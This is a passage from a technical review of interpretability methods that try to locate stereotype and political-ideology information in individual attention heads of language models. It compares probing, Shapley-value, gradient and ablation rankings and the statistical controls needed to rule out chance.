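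They then tested the probes, which had been fitted to politicians, on news outlets. They prompted the models with the names of 400 US outlets and averaged the predictions from the 32 heads that had done best on politicians. These predictions correlated with Ad Fontes Media's ratings of the outlets' political slant at 0.798 in Llama-2, 0.764 in Mistral and 0.720 in Vicuna. A probe that had only memorised facts about individual politicians would have failed this test. But the models' training data probably contains many descriptions of Fox News as conservative, just as it does for well-known Republicans, so the result suggests that the political reputations of outlets and politicians lie along a similar direction in these heads. An equivalent test for stereotypes would be to fit the probes on occupations and test them on nationalities.

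The probes did less well on political parties outside the United States. Across 411 of these parties, Llama-2's probes reached an overall correlation of 0.531. The correlation was 0.920 for New Zealand and 0.916 for Australia, but weak or negative for some other countries.

Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) used the yes-or-no version of the method in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*. They fitted a probe to each head of Llama-3.1-8B to separate liberal from conservative texts, using 1,280 English examples of each. The probe on the best head, in layer 30, had an accuracy of 90%, compared with 50% for guessing. Layers 11, 13 and 26 to 31 also had accuracies above 80%. This accuracy isn't comparable with a rank correlation of 0.90, because it measures sorting into two classes rather than ordering along a scale. The texts also express political views, whereas Kim and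 colleagues' prompts supply little more than a name.

### What the prompt asks for

SCoUT's prompts contain the group's name and a brief description of the dimension. The description is the same for every group, so it can't distinguish nurses from bankers by itself, but it can affect what the model computes about them. If a prompt defines warmth and then mentions nurses, the model may start to compute how warm nurses are, much as it did when Wu and colleagues collected the pairwise choices. The probe might then detect that computation rather than an association that is present whenever a text mentions nurses.

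The warmth and competence prompts also contain different descriptions. If different heads score well on the two dimensions, the cause might be the wording.

Results from another method suggest this concern is serious. In *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, Alam (2026) asked a model the same 60 questions under four sets of instructions, such as to answer briefly or to explain in detail, and calculated a bias score for ten fixed heads on each response. The choice of instructions explained 64% of the variation in the scores, while whether the response was fair or unfair explained 27%. These percentages don't apply to SCoUT, because the scores aren't probe correlations and the instructions greatly changed the length of the responses. But they show that the prompt can affect a head's score more than the property a researcher wants to measure does.

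A direct way to check is to keep the names and remove the topic. Nourji (2026), in *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, repeated the study of Congress with three models, matching the original 0.854 for Llama-2. Nourji then replaced the request for a political statement with an instruction to spell the politician's name backwards:

| Model | Political prompt | Name-reversal prompt |
|---|---|---|
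| Llama-2-7B | 0.854 | 0.771 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.881 | 0.682 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.833 | 0.692 |

Much of the information was therefore available from the name alone, but the political prompt made it easier to decode. The prompt also affected which heads did best. Nourji ranked all the heads of each model under different conditions and compared the rankings. The rankings correlated at 0.85 to 0.92 between the US Congress and the European Parliament, which used almost the same prompt, but at only 0.48 to 0.62 between the political prompts and the name-reversal prompt.

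Wu and colleagues could run the same control by using their 98 groups in a task unrelated to warmth or competence. If the same heads ranked highest, the case that these heads carry stereotypes in ordinary text would be much stronger.

### Averaging over tokens or keeping one

Nourji recorded each head's output at the last token of the prompt, which comes after the whole name. In the political prompts this token is always "that", so anything that distinguishes one politician from another must have reached it through attention from the tokens of the name. However, the model also predicts its next word at this token, so the head outputs may reflect the statement the model is about to write.

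Another option is to read the head's output at the group's name, but a tokenizer may split the name into pieces. If "housekeepers" becomes "house" and "keepers", the output at "house" contains no information from "keepers", because each token in models like Llama attends only to itself and earlier tokens. Reading the output at the last piece is safer.

Wu and colleagues average each head's output over the tokens instead:

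$$\bar{z}_g = \frac{1}{T_g} \sum_{t=1}^{T_g} z_{g,t}$$

where $T_g$ is the number of tokens. This avoids having to choose a position, but it causes two problems if the average covers the whole prompt, as it appears to.

One is that averaging dilutes the signal. Tokens before the group's name have the same head outputs for every group, because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. If only 3 of 20 tokens carry information about the group, averaging reduces the differences between groups to 15% of their size at those tokens. The sum $s^2$ then falls to about 2% of what it would have been, so a fixed λ suppresses the signal much more strongly.

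Averaging also makes the vector depend on the length of the name. Suppose that 12 tokens come before the name and 3 after it, and that the first entries of the head's outputs at those 12 tokens add up to 6. With a one-token name, the prompt is 16 tokens long, so the 12 tokens contribute 6/16 = 0.375 to the first entry of the average. With a three-token name, they contribute 6/18 = 0.333. A probe could use this difference to tell the groups apart by name length, even if the head responded identically to all of them.

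This matters because name length can be related to stereotypes. SCoUT's list includes combinations such as "poor White", and adding "poor" both lengthens a name and lowers the group's status. It would be easy to check how well the number of tokens in a name predicts its utility, or to average over only the name's tokens.

### SCoUT's results for single heads

Wu and colleagues applied the procedure to LLaMA3.3-70B, which has 80 layers of 64 heads, or 5,120 heads. The best head reached ρ = 0.83 for warmth and 0.90 for competence. The top 1%, about 51 heads, averaged 0.728 for warmth and 0.794 for competence. The strong correlations were mostly in the upper-middle layers.

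They don't state whether they calculated these correlations on groups they had kept out of the fitting. They held back some pairwise choices to test the utilities, but they mention no such split of the groups for the probes. They also don't give the value of λ or a result for shuffled utilities. The paper's AAAI page lists no code or supplement, and the conference talk's page on Underline (2026), a site that hosts recorded lectures, offers only the slides and the paper.

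The correlations could come from the training groups even though they are below 1.0. A probe with no penalty could score 1.0 on those groups, but a large penalty would lower the score, and there is some evidence of one. Averaged over the 20 best heads, the predicted warmth of the ten highest groups is only 0.087 above that of the ten lowest. If the utilities are roughly normally distributed, their actual values should differ by about 3.5. If the probes were predicting the normalised utilities, the penalty must have shrunk their predictions drastically.

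With a penalty that large, correlations on training groups mean very little. Imagine a head whose output consists of 128 independent random numbers for each group. As λ becomes very large, the correlation between the probe's predictions and the utilities of the $n$ groups used to fit it approaches roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{128}{128 + n}}$$

With $n = 98$ this is 0.75, even though the head carries no information. Real head outputs vary mostly along fewer directions, so the figure for a real head without stereotype information would be lower. Still, if SCoUT's correlations were computed on the training groups, we can't take 0.728 as evidence that warmth is decodable.

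Nourji compared training and test scores using more data than SCoUT has. For the US Congress, the best head's correlation was only 0.010 to 0.023 higher on the politicians used for fitting than on the others. For 695 members of the European Parliament, the difference was 0.075 to 0.169. The test scores were also lower, at 0.415 to 0.667, and the models probably know less about most of these politicians. SCoUT has one-seventh as many examples, so its difference could easily be larger.

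If the correlations were measured on unseen groups, they are strong evidence that warmth and competence, as defined by the model's own choices, can be decoded from single heads under these prompts.

### Whether a few heads carry most of it

Wu and colleagues go further and conclude that the information is "sparsely localized rather than uniformly distributed". Their evidence is the average for the top 1% and a map of the correlations by layer and head. The map suggests that some layers are better than others, but the average for the top 1% means little without the average for the other 99%, which they don't report.

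The number of heads that a researcher keeps is no guide either, because it depends on the purpose:

| Study | Model | Examples | Best head | Heads kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 552 politicians | ρ = 0.854 | 32 of 1,024, to predict slant |
| Gurgurov and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 2,560 texts | 90% accuracy | 256 of 1,024, to steer the model |
| Wu and colleagues | LLaMA3.3-70B | 98 groups | ρ = 0.83 (warmth), 0.90 (competence) | 20 of 5,120, to score words |

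Kim and colleagues tested how prediction changes with the number of heads used. In Llama-2, averaging the predictions of the best 32 heads raised ρ to 0.870, from 0.854 for the best single head. Averaging more heads eventually lowered ρ, but only slightly, to 0.848 with 512 heads, half the model's total. That average includes the best heads, so it doesn't show that all 512 predict well. But the researchers also found that many or most heads in the middle layers scored around 0.8 on their own, and the ten best were nearly tied, at 0.837 to 0.854. Information about political ideology is clearly spread across more than a handful of heads in these models.

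In SCoUT, the top 1% of heads average about 0.10 below the peak score on both dimensions, compared with only 0.011 below it for Llama-2's political probes. Stereotype information might therefore be concentrated in fewer heads than political information. But luck could also explain part of SCoUT's gap, because the peak is the highest of 5,120 scores and, with 98 groups, a correlation near 0.73 has a typical sampling error of about 0.05.

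There is a simple reason to expect many heads to score well. By the upper-middle layers, earlier layers have had plenty of opportunity to add information about the group to the residual stream. Suppose the residual stream at the group's name contains an amount $a$ of warmth along some direction $d$. A head multiplies the residual stream by its value matrix $W_V$, so its value vector contains

$$a\, W_V d$$

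Any other head that attends to the name will pick up some trace of warmth unless its matrix sends $d$ to zero, even if the head's function has nothing to do with stereotypes. The overlap is greater in LLaMA3.3-70B because the 64 heads in a layer share eight sets of keys and values. The heads in each group of eight use identical value vectors and differ only in how much attention they give each token.

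Studies of whole layers also find the information in many layers. In *Artificial Impressions*, the warmth and competence probes at most layers outperformed a classifier based only on which words each prompt contained, when both were tested on held-out prompts. *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) compared stereotype probes with probes fitted to shuffled labels. In three multilingual models, the stereotype probes outperformed these controls from about the eighth layer onward, although for sexual orientation the difference was very small in several combinations of model and language. Neither study probed individual heads, so a few heads might still supply much of the information in later layers.

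Low scores in the remaining heads wouldn't by themselves prove that the information is concentrated in a few heads. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) argues that a linear probe's performance depends on the model, the shape of the representation, the share of inputs that carry the signal and the number of examples. A head that scores 0.4 with 98 groups and activations averaged over the whole prompt might score much higher with 500 groups and activations read at the name.

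## Ranking heads by ablation and by gradients

Probing each head separately can't show whether a head adds anything the others lack. Other methods rank heads by measuring what changes when a researcher switches one off or turns it down slightly, leaving the rest of the model in place.

### Shapley values

Ma and colleagues freeze a model's weights and train one classifier on top of the whole model to tell stereotypical sentences from others. They then measure how much each head contributes to the classifier's accuracy using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among the players who earned it together.

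The calculation starts with every head switched off. The heads come on one at a time in a random order, and each head gets credit for the change in accuracy when it comes on. Averaging over many random orders gives the head's Shapley value:

$$\phi_h = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\left[v(P_k \cup \{h\}) - v(P_k)\right]$$

Here $m$ is the number of orders, $P_k$ is the set of heads already on when head $h$ joins in order $k$, and $v(S)$ is the accuracy when only the heads in $S$ are on. BERT's 144 heads have too many possible orders to try them all, so Ma and colleagues sample 250. This still takes about 36,000 accuracy measurements per dataset.

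Suppose a classifier has an accuracy of 0.50 with two heads turned off, 0.70 with either one on, and 0.72 with both on. The head turned on first adds 0.20, and the other adds 0.02. Each head comes first in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of (0.20 + 0.02)/2 = 0.11. The two values sum to the total gain of 0.22.

Leave-one-out scoring instead removes each head in turn from the complete model. Removing either of the same two heads lowers accuracy from 0.72 to 0.70, so each scores only 0.02, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that neither matters. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) proved in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* that leave-one-out scores and attention weights can't be Shapley values except in a degenerate case.

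Shapley values have their own difficulty with redundancy because they divide credit equally among interchangeable heads. If ten such heads together raise accuracy by 0.20, each gets 0.02. A single head that always adds 0.03, regardless of which other heads are active, then ranks above all ten. The top of a Shapley ranking can therefore miss information that many heads carry.

Most of the measurements also come from badly damaged models. When a head is switched on, half of the others are still switched off on average, and BERT probably can't process a sentence normally without 70 of its heads. A head that helps the model process sentences normally again could score highly even if it has nothing to do with stereotypes.

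### How many heads matter, and whether they are the same ones

Ma and colleagues ranked the heads of six models: BERT, RoBERTa, and two sizes each of T5 and Flan-T5. They ranked the heads separately for each of four datasets, including WinoBias. In BERT and RoBERTa, the heads with the highest values were mostly in layers 9 to 12, the last third of the model.

They checked the rankings by removing heads from the top of the list and, separately, from the bottom. Accuracy depended mainly on the highest-ranked 15 to 30% of heads (22 to 43 heads in BERT). Removing heads with negative or slightly positive values reduced accuracy little and sometimes improved it. Many heads therefore contribute little to detecting stereotypes, but the group that matters is much larger than the 1% that Wu and colleagues highlight in SCoUT.

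For the same model, head rankings varied a lot between datasets, with rank correlations of only 0.10 to 0.42. Ma and colleagues suggest that this is because head orders were sampled randomly and many heads have similar functions.

Their own checks make the sampling explanation less likely. When they changed the random seed on a single dataset, BERT's rankings correlated at 0.96 to 0.97. Rankings from 250, 500, 750 and 1,000 orders correlated at 0.96 to 0.98. Sampling noise large enough to reduce agreement between datasets to 0.42 or less should have lowered these correlations too. Redundancy alone doesn't explain the result either, because interchangeable heads should get equal credit on every dataset.

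It seems more likely that the datasets test different things. WinoBias depends on pronouns and occupations, while many StereoSet items depend on whether an adjective is pleasant. If the classifiers learn different cues, they will need different heads.

However, the most important heads can be the same even when the correlation across all 144 heads is low, because most heads contribute little and small differences among them can change their order without affecting the top of the list. Ma and colleagues tested whether a ranking from one dataset was useful on another. Accuracy stayed fairly stable when they removed the lowest-ranked heads and dropped noticeably when they removed the highest-ranked ones. They conclude that a similar set of heads detects stereotypes in all four datasets.

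The rankings seem to have something in common, but stereotypes may not be the reason. Any head that BERT needs for processing English sentences would rank highly on all four datasets. One way to test this would be to rank the heads on an unrelated task, such as telling questions from statements, and see whether the same heads rank highest.

The ranking also depends on how the researchers train the classifier. When Ma and colleagues trained BERT's weights along with the classifier, the new rankings correlated with the originals at only 0.35 to 0.69. Some change is natural, since this training alters the heads themselves, but a list of stereotype heads for the original BERT may be a poor guide to a version trained further.

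### Shapley values for GPT-2 and Llama

D'Souza adapted the method to GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2 1B. Each example paired the head outputs for a stereotypical sentence with those for its anti-stereotypical counterpart, in random order, and the probe had to identify which outputs came from the stereotypical sentence. This is easier than judging a sentence alone, because the probe can compare the two.

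The probe was also far more flexible than a linear one. For GPT-2 Small, it passed 18,432 inputs to a layer of 1,024 units. That layer alone had about 19 million weights, while there were only 4,229 examples.

D'Souza ranked the heads using 200 random orders, then ranked the individual entries in the outputs of the top 10% of heads. Unlike Ma and colleagues, D'Souza removed heads only from the probe's input, so the language model ran normally. Removing about 20% of the heads, or about 5% of the entries, reduced the probes' accuracy to chance, from 73% for GPT-2 Small and 80% for Llama.

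These percentages describe only the trained probe. A probe that relies on certain heads will fail without them, but a new probe trained on the other 80% of heads might do just as well. D'Souza mentions that probes on individual layers were about as accurate as the probe on all layers combined. Each layer of GPT-2 Small contains only 8% of the model's heads, so several layers probably hold their own copy of the information. Each copy might still depend on a few heads within its layer, which a researcher could test by removing those heads and retraining the probe.

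The 5% figure probably overstates the concentration further. All the ranked entries belong to the top 10% of heads, yet removing those heads completely did not reduce accuracy to chance. That required removing about 20% of heads. The 5% figure is probably this low because D'Souza removed only the entries with positive Shapley values, leaving those with negative values to push the probe towards wrong answers.

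### Gradients of a bias score

Shapley values require so many measurements that computing them for large models takes a lot of computation. The method of Yang and colleagues (preprint 2023, workshop 2025) needs only one run of the model and one backward pass. It multiplies each head's output by a number $m_h$, which is 1 in the normal model and 0 when the head is off. The backward pass then calculates how a bias score would respond to a small change in each $m_h$.

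Their bias score is the Sentence Encoder Association Test, or SEAT, which measures associations between words from the model's final-layer vectors. For gender, it uses a set $A$ of feminine words such as "she", a set $B$ of masculine words such as "he", and two sets of words that stereotypes link to women ($X$) and to men ($Y$). The association of a word $w$ with women rather than men is

$$s(w) = \text{mean}_{a \in A}\cos(w,a) - \text{mean}_{b \in B}\cos(w,b)$$

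where the cosine is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. If "emotional" has an average cosine of 0.50 with the feminine words and 0.44 with the masculine ones, its association is 0.06. The bias score compares the two sets of stereotyped words:

$$L = \frac{\left|\text{mean}_{x \in X}\, s(x) - \text{mean}_{y \in Y}\, s(y)\right|}{\text{std}_{w \in X \cup Y}\, s(w)}$$

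and the score of head $h$ is the derivative

$$b_h = \frac{\partial L}{\partial m_h}$$

Yang and colleagues call a head biased if its $b_h$ is positive, which means that turning the head down slightly would reduce the model's bias score. In BERT, 45 of the 144 heads had positive scores for gender. Most scores were close to zero, but a few were much higher.

The count of 45 includes every head that scored above zero, however slightly, so it doesn't measure how widely the stereotype is spread. Because $L$ is an absolute value, the sign of every head's score also depends on the direction of the model's overall association. If a different word list reversed that direction, a head that had strengthened the association would weaken it, and its score would become negative. This matters most for models with little overall bias. BERT's SEAT score for gender was 1.35, but GPT-2 Small's was 0.351 and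 LLaMA-2's was 0.27. The word lists for race are also very short, with three pairs of group words and ten stereotyped words.

The gradient has the same difficulty with redundant heads as leave-one-out scoring. Suppose that in the example with two redundant heads, accuracy depends on their switches like this:

$$v = 0.50 + 0.20\,m_1 + 0.20\,m_2 - 0.18\,m_1 m_2$$

Setting the switches to 0 or 1 gives the original values of 0.50, 0.70 and 0.72. With both heads on, the derivative with respect to $m_1$ is 0.20 − 0.18 = 0.02, far below the Shapley value of 0.11. In practice, accuracy changes in jumps and has no useful derivative, so researchers need a smooth score like SEAT to use gradients. *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values* (2024) points out that Shapley values don't require a smooth score.

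A gradient can also miss the effect of switching a head off completely. A head affects the final vectors both directly and through later layers. For a small change, these effects may cancel out even though removing the head would have a large effect. *AtP* (2024), which uses gradients to estimate the importance of a model's parts, identifies this cancellation as one reason important parts are missed.

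The approximation can still work well for the most important heads. On a task unrelated to stereotypes, *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) compared gradient estimates for Llama-3.1-70B with the measured effects of replacing each head's output. The two lists of the top 20 heads overlapped by 95%, but the rank correlation across all heads was only 0.60. If the same is true of Yang and colleagues' scores, we can trust the ranking more for the highest-scoring heads than for heads near zero, where many of the 45 lie.

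A newer ranking uses the size of gradients but ignores their sign. In *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads*, Jahan (2026) swapped "he" and "she" in WinoBias sentences, measured how sensitive the pronoun's probability was to each head's attention weights in each version, and averaged the results. The average doesn't show whether a head responds differently to the two pronouns, so a head that only helps the model predict that the sentence needs a pronoun could still rank highly.

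Jahan compared three versions of this ranking in BERT, GPT-2 and a smaller version of each. Within each model, the rankings correlated above 0.9 and shared 15 to 20 of their top 20 heads. But all three combine the same gradients in slightly different ways, so we would expect them to agree whether or not they measure bias. Jahan calls the selected heads candidate locations for bias and doesn't claim a causal explanation.

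### Swapping the group in a sentence

Yang and colleagues checked their biased heads by swapping words such as "women" and "men" in sentences and comparing the attention weights. The sentences came from TheRedPill, a Reddit community whose posts contain many stereotypes about women. Each contained one gender word and one word stereotypically linked to that gender.

In one example, a biased head in BERT gave "women" a normalised weight of 0.0167 when it processed "emotional". When "men" replaced "women" in the sentence, the head gave "men" only 0.0073. The same swap hardly changed the weight in a randomly chosen regular head.

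For the main test, they used 500 pairs of sentences and checked whether the average weight was higher in the original sentences than in the swapped ones. They also ran a version for race, with swaps such as "black" to "white" in sentences containing words like "criminal". The t-statistic divides the average change by its standard error, and a value above about 1.65 is significant in their one-sided test:

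| Model and stereotype | Biased heads | Regular heads |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, gender | 3.182 | −1.478 |
| GPT-2 Small, gender | 2.897 | 0.213 |
| BERT, race | 2.324 | −0.107 |

The biased heads pass in all three cases and the regular heads in none. But Yang and colleagues test each set of heads against zero, which doesn't show that the two sets differ. If the two sets have equal standard errors and their errors are independent, the t-statistics for the difference are about 3.3, 1.9 and 1.7. The result for gender in BERT would then be clear and the other two borderline. The real values could be higher or lower, because both sets are tested on the same sentences and their errors may be correlated.

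These heads attend more to a group word when it fits the stereotype. This is some evidence of an association between group and trait, although the test examines attention weights, not head outputs. Some of the change might also reflect how unusual the swapped sentences are, since they are artificial and the originals come from people.

More recent work still uses attention weights in this way. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026) compared how much heads in three Qwen models attended to stereotypical and anti-stereotypical words, and found clusters of heads that attended more to one or the other. In Qwen2.5-7B, these clusters were around layer 8 and in layers 14 to 17.

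### Removing heads without a classifier or a gradient

The most direct approach is to remove a head and measure the model's bias again. Zayed, Mordido and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness-Aware Structured Pruning in Transformers*, did this for the heads of six models, from DistilGPT-2 to Llama 2 7B. They had each model continue sentences that mention different social groups and used a separate model to rate how toxic the continuations were. The bias is the sum of the differences between each group's toxicity and the average, ignoring sign. If continuations about two groups have toxicities of 0.6 and 0.8, the average is 0.7 and the bias is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. A head's score is the model's bias with the head minus its bias without it.

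This ranking is based on the model's output, so it comes closer than a probe to showing that the model uses a head. However, differences in toxicity are only a rough guide to stereotypes. A model that always described nurses as caring and engineers as clever would be stereotyping both groups, but it could get a bias score of zero.

Zayed and colleagues also warn that the effects of removing single heads don't add up to the effect of removing several. In the example with two redundant heads, removing either one alone has an effect of 0.02, but removing both has an effect of 0.22.

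Leteno, Gourru and colleagues (2024), in *An investigation of structures responsible for gender bias in BERT and DistilBERT*, seem to contradict the idea that bias is concentrated in particular heads. They trained BERT and DistilBERT, a version with half as many layers, to identify people's occupations from short biographies. They then removed heads and measured the difference in how often the classifier assigned an occupation to men and to women with the same true occupation. They conclude in the abstract that "every attention head uniformly encodes bias", except in rare occupations with a strong gender imbalance.

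But each of the experiment's 12 ablations switched off the heads with the same number in every layer, for example head 5 in all 12 layers of BERT, rather than a single head. Heads that share a number have no special connection, so each ablation removed an arbitrary group of 12 heads from BERT or 6 from DistilBERT. Similar results for these groups don't show that the heads within them carry equal amounts of bias, but they are evidence that no single head was responsible for most of the gap, because the ablation that included such a head should have stood out.

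The exception for rare occupations is also uncertain. For each occupation, Leteno and colleagues subtracted the smallest gender gap across the 12 ablations from the largest. This difference was greatest for rare occupations dominated by one gender, where the gaps are also hardest to measure. Paralegals, for instance, make up 0.44% of the 217,197 biographies and 84% of them are women, which leaves only about 150 men. With so few men, the gap would vary considerably by chance, and the largest and smallest of 12 values could be far apart even if every ablation had the same effect.

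When Leteno and colleagues retrained the classifier, different heads had the largest effects. We would expect this from noise, but retraining might also have changed which heads the classifier relied on. The study gives some evidence that no single head dominates gender bias in this task, but it doesn't establish that the bias is spread evenly across heads.

### When the rankings should differ

These methods' results should differ most when many heads carry the same information. Probes on single heads would then give all of them high scores, Shapley values would give each a small share of the credit, and gradients and leave-one-out scores would be close to zero. A head that ranks high with a probe but low with the other methods may carry information that many other heads also carry, or information that the model doesn't use.

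Rankings can also disagree because they measure different kinds of bias. In BERT, Ma and colleagues' top heads are mostly in the last four layers, while Yang and colleagues find biased heads in all layers. Ma and colleagues' classifier labels whole sentences, whereas SEAT compares the vectors of individual words, so each method could be right about the bias it measures. A head-by-head comparison would show how much the two rankings overlap.

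As with probes, the choice of prompt can change the ranking. Alam ranked the heads of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct twice, once from direct answers and once from step-by-step reasoning. After a correction for measurement noise, the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.29 to 0.49, depending on a detail of the method. These estimates are rough because only nine of the step-by-step responses counted as unfair.

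| Ranking | What a high rank means | Why it may differ from the others |
|---|---|---|
| One probe per head (Wu and colleagues) | A linear probe can predict the stereotype score from this head alone | Ranks redundant and unused heads highly |
| Shapley values in the running model (Ma and colleagues) | Switching the head on helps a classifier detect stereotypes, on average | Divides credit among redundant heads and may reward heads that any reading task needs |
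| Shapley values on a probe's input (D'Souza) | The trained probe relies on this head's output | Depends on which of several similar heads the probe learned to use |
| Gradient of a bias score (Yang and colleagues) | Turning the head down slightly would weaken the model's word associations | Gives redundant heads low scores and can miss the effect of full removal |
| Size of the gradient (Jahan) | The probability of a pronoun is sensitive to the head's attention weights | Includes heads that treat "he" and "she" alike |
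| Leave-one-out (Zayed and colleagues) | Removing the head makes toxicity more equal across groups | Gives redundant heads low scores and ignores stereotypes that aren't toxic |

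## Ruling out chance and surface cues

A head can score well on a probe without carrying any stereotype. The probe may have fitted noise, or the researcher may have picked, from several thousand heads, one that scored well by chance. The head may instead carry something simpler that tends to correlate with warmth or competence, such as how common a group's name is. Most of these explanations take little compute to test, because new probes can reuse activations the researcher has already recorded.

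### Fitting random scores

A linear probe on one of LLaMA3.3-70B's 5,120 heads has 129 numbers to adjust, the 128 weights and the constant. Each of SCoUT's 98 groups supplies one equation:

$$w \cdot z_g + b = u_g$$

With more unknowns than equations, an exact solution almost always exists, whatever the utilities are. Suppose the head outputs for three groups are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and we give the groups random scores of 5, −2 and 7. The weights (9, 2) and the constant −4 reproduce all three scores. Any other three scores would also have a solution, so we can't learn anything about the head from a perfect fit to the training groups.

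In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) found this problem with an image-recognition network. They fitted probes without a penalty to detect 148 kinds of object, using 100 training images for each. Every probe classified all its training images correctly, but average accuracy on new images was 81%, compared with 50% for guessing.

A ridge penalty prevents an exact fit, but the training score can still be high. As we saw for SCoUT, a heavily penalised probe on 128 random numbers typically reaches a correlation of about 0.75 on the groups used to fit it. A head with no stereotype information would do about as well, and the best of 5,120 such heads would reach about 0.85 by chance. A lighter penalty would push all these correlations closer to 1.

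Giving the probe fewer inputs leaves it less room to fit noise. An unpenalised probe with $k$ random inputs has a typical correlation on its $n$ training groups of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{n-1}}$$

With 98 groups, a linear probe fitted to random labels would reach a correlation of about 0.72 by chance if it had 50 inputs, and about 0.32 if it had 10. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, used small probes as a control when looking for concepts such as ambition and envy in a model's activations. Their probes still worked well after they compressed the activations to fewer than 80 numbers. They had at least 8,000 texts for each concept, so probes that small had little chance of memorising the labels. With only 98 groups, even ten inputs leave some room for luck, so testing the probe on unseen groups is a more reliable safeguard than making it small.

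### The luckiest of 5,120 heads

Testing on unseen groups solves the problem of overfitting, but picking the highest-scoring head still introduces selection bias. Among 5,120 heads with no stereotype information, the highest score will be well above zero by chance.

We can estimate how far above. When a probe's predictions have no relation to the utilities, ρ averages zero across repeated trials, and its standard deviation is

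$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-1}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{97}} \approx 0.102$$

With this many groups, the distribution of ρ is close to normal. A normal variable lands more than 3.5 standard deviations above its mean about once in 4,300 draws, so we expect roughly one of 5,120 independent draws to be that high. The largest draw is on average about 3.7 standard deviations above the mean, so the best useless head should score about 3.7 × 0.102 ≈ 0.38.

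The same reasoning applies to the political probes described earlier. For Kim and colleagues' 1,024 heads and two halves of 276 politicians, it predicts that the best score among uninformative heads would be about 0.14, close to the 0.15 they got with shuffled scores.

The calculation treats the heads as independent. Similar heads amount to fewer independent draws, so the true figure for LLaMA3.3-70B is probably below 0.38.

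Selection alone therefore can't produce SCoUT's peak correlation of 0.90 for competence, which is almost nine standard deviations above zero, provided the prediction for each of the 98 groups comes from a probe that wasn't trained on that group. Cross-validation does this by splitting the groups into several parts and predicting each part with a probe trained on the others. If the probes were scored on their own training groups, they could reach 0.90 even if the heads carried no stereotype information.

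A smaller test set also raises the best score expected by chance. With only 20 held-out groups, the best of 5,120 useless heads would reach about 0.7, and with 10 groups, about 0.9.

Rather than rely on a formula, a researcher can shuffle the utilities among the groups, refit all 5,120 probes, record the best score, and repeat the whole procedure many times. Each shuffle uses the real head outputs, so the comparison allows for heads that resemble each other. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends this kind of test and gives the p-value as

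$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

Here $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the real best score, $T_b$ is the best score in shuffle $b$, and $B$ is the number of shuffles. If no shuffle reaches the real score, 100 shuffles give a $\hat{p}$ of 1/101, or about 0.01, and 20 are enough to bring it below 0.05.

Picking the highest-scoring heads also exaggerates the scores of heads that do carry information, because a top score is usually partly due to chance. To get a fair estimate, researchers should choose the heads using some of the groups and report their scores on others.

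### Names that share words

A group is not truly unseen if its name contains words from the training groups. SCoUT's list includes "poor White". If a list also contains "poor Black", and only one of the two is in the training data, the probe can learn to associate "poor" with low competence and then correctly predict low competence for the other. We would count this as a success on a new group, even though the probe had only learned about one adjective.

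The adjective "poor" in a group's name also makes it hard to tell whether a head is responding to a trait word or to an association with the group. *Understanding and Countering Stereotypes* (2021), which placed StereoSet's groups on the warmth and competence dimensions, found that descriptions of Africans often used words such as "poor" and "uneducated", which put the group low on competence. When "poor" is part of the group's name, a head could respond to that word without associating competence with any race.

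The remedy is to hold out whole families of names that share a word. If "poor White" is in the test data, so is every other name containing "poor". "White" creates a second family, which includes "rich White", so a strict split keeps both families out of the training data. This quickly reduces the number of groups left for training. A less demanding alternative is to drop the combined names and check whether the same heads still score well.

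### Random labels and memorised words

A probe with enough capacity can memorise the right label for each word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much of a probe's success could come from such memorisation. They trained probes to identify a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model older than BERT.

Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by recognising the words. They call this a control task. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real parts of speech minus its accuracy on the random ones.

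| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to 10 dimensions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The network was barely more accurate than the linear probe on the real labels, but far better at memorising random ones. This is a good reason to prefer linear probes on attention heads. It also counts against the flexible classifier D'Souza used, whose first layer alone had millions of weights.

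Ranking parts of a model by selectivity instead of accuracy can change which one comes first. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, so probes there rely on it more. Ranking attention heads by raw probe score could similarly favor heads that most clearly preserve the identity of the group's name.

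The method needs some adaptation for group stereotypes. A probe can succeed on random labels only for words it saw in training. If each group appears in one prompt and the test groups are new, the probe has no way to predict their random scores, so the control result should be near zero for any probe. The control then serves mainly to catch mistakes, such as a test group that also appears in the training data. It becomes a more demanding test when a researcher writes several prompts per group and splits the data by prompt, because a probe that learned the random score for "nurses" from one prompt could then predict it in another.

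A small change to the control would show whether the probe can use words that group names share. The researcher gives each word a random score and labels each group with the sum of its words' scores, so "poor White" gets the score of "poor" plus the score of "White". If the probe predicts these labels for test groups, the split has left words in the test names that also appear in the training names.

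*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for not resembling natural language. A word like "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control it always has the same label, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when the probes used activations from a model with random weights. Control accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, and a difference in selectivity between two heads can have more than one cause.

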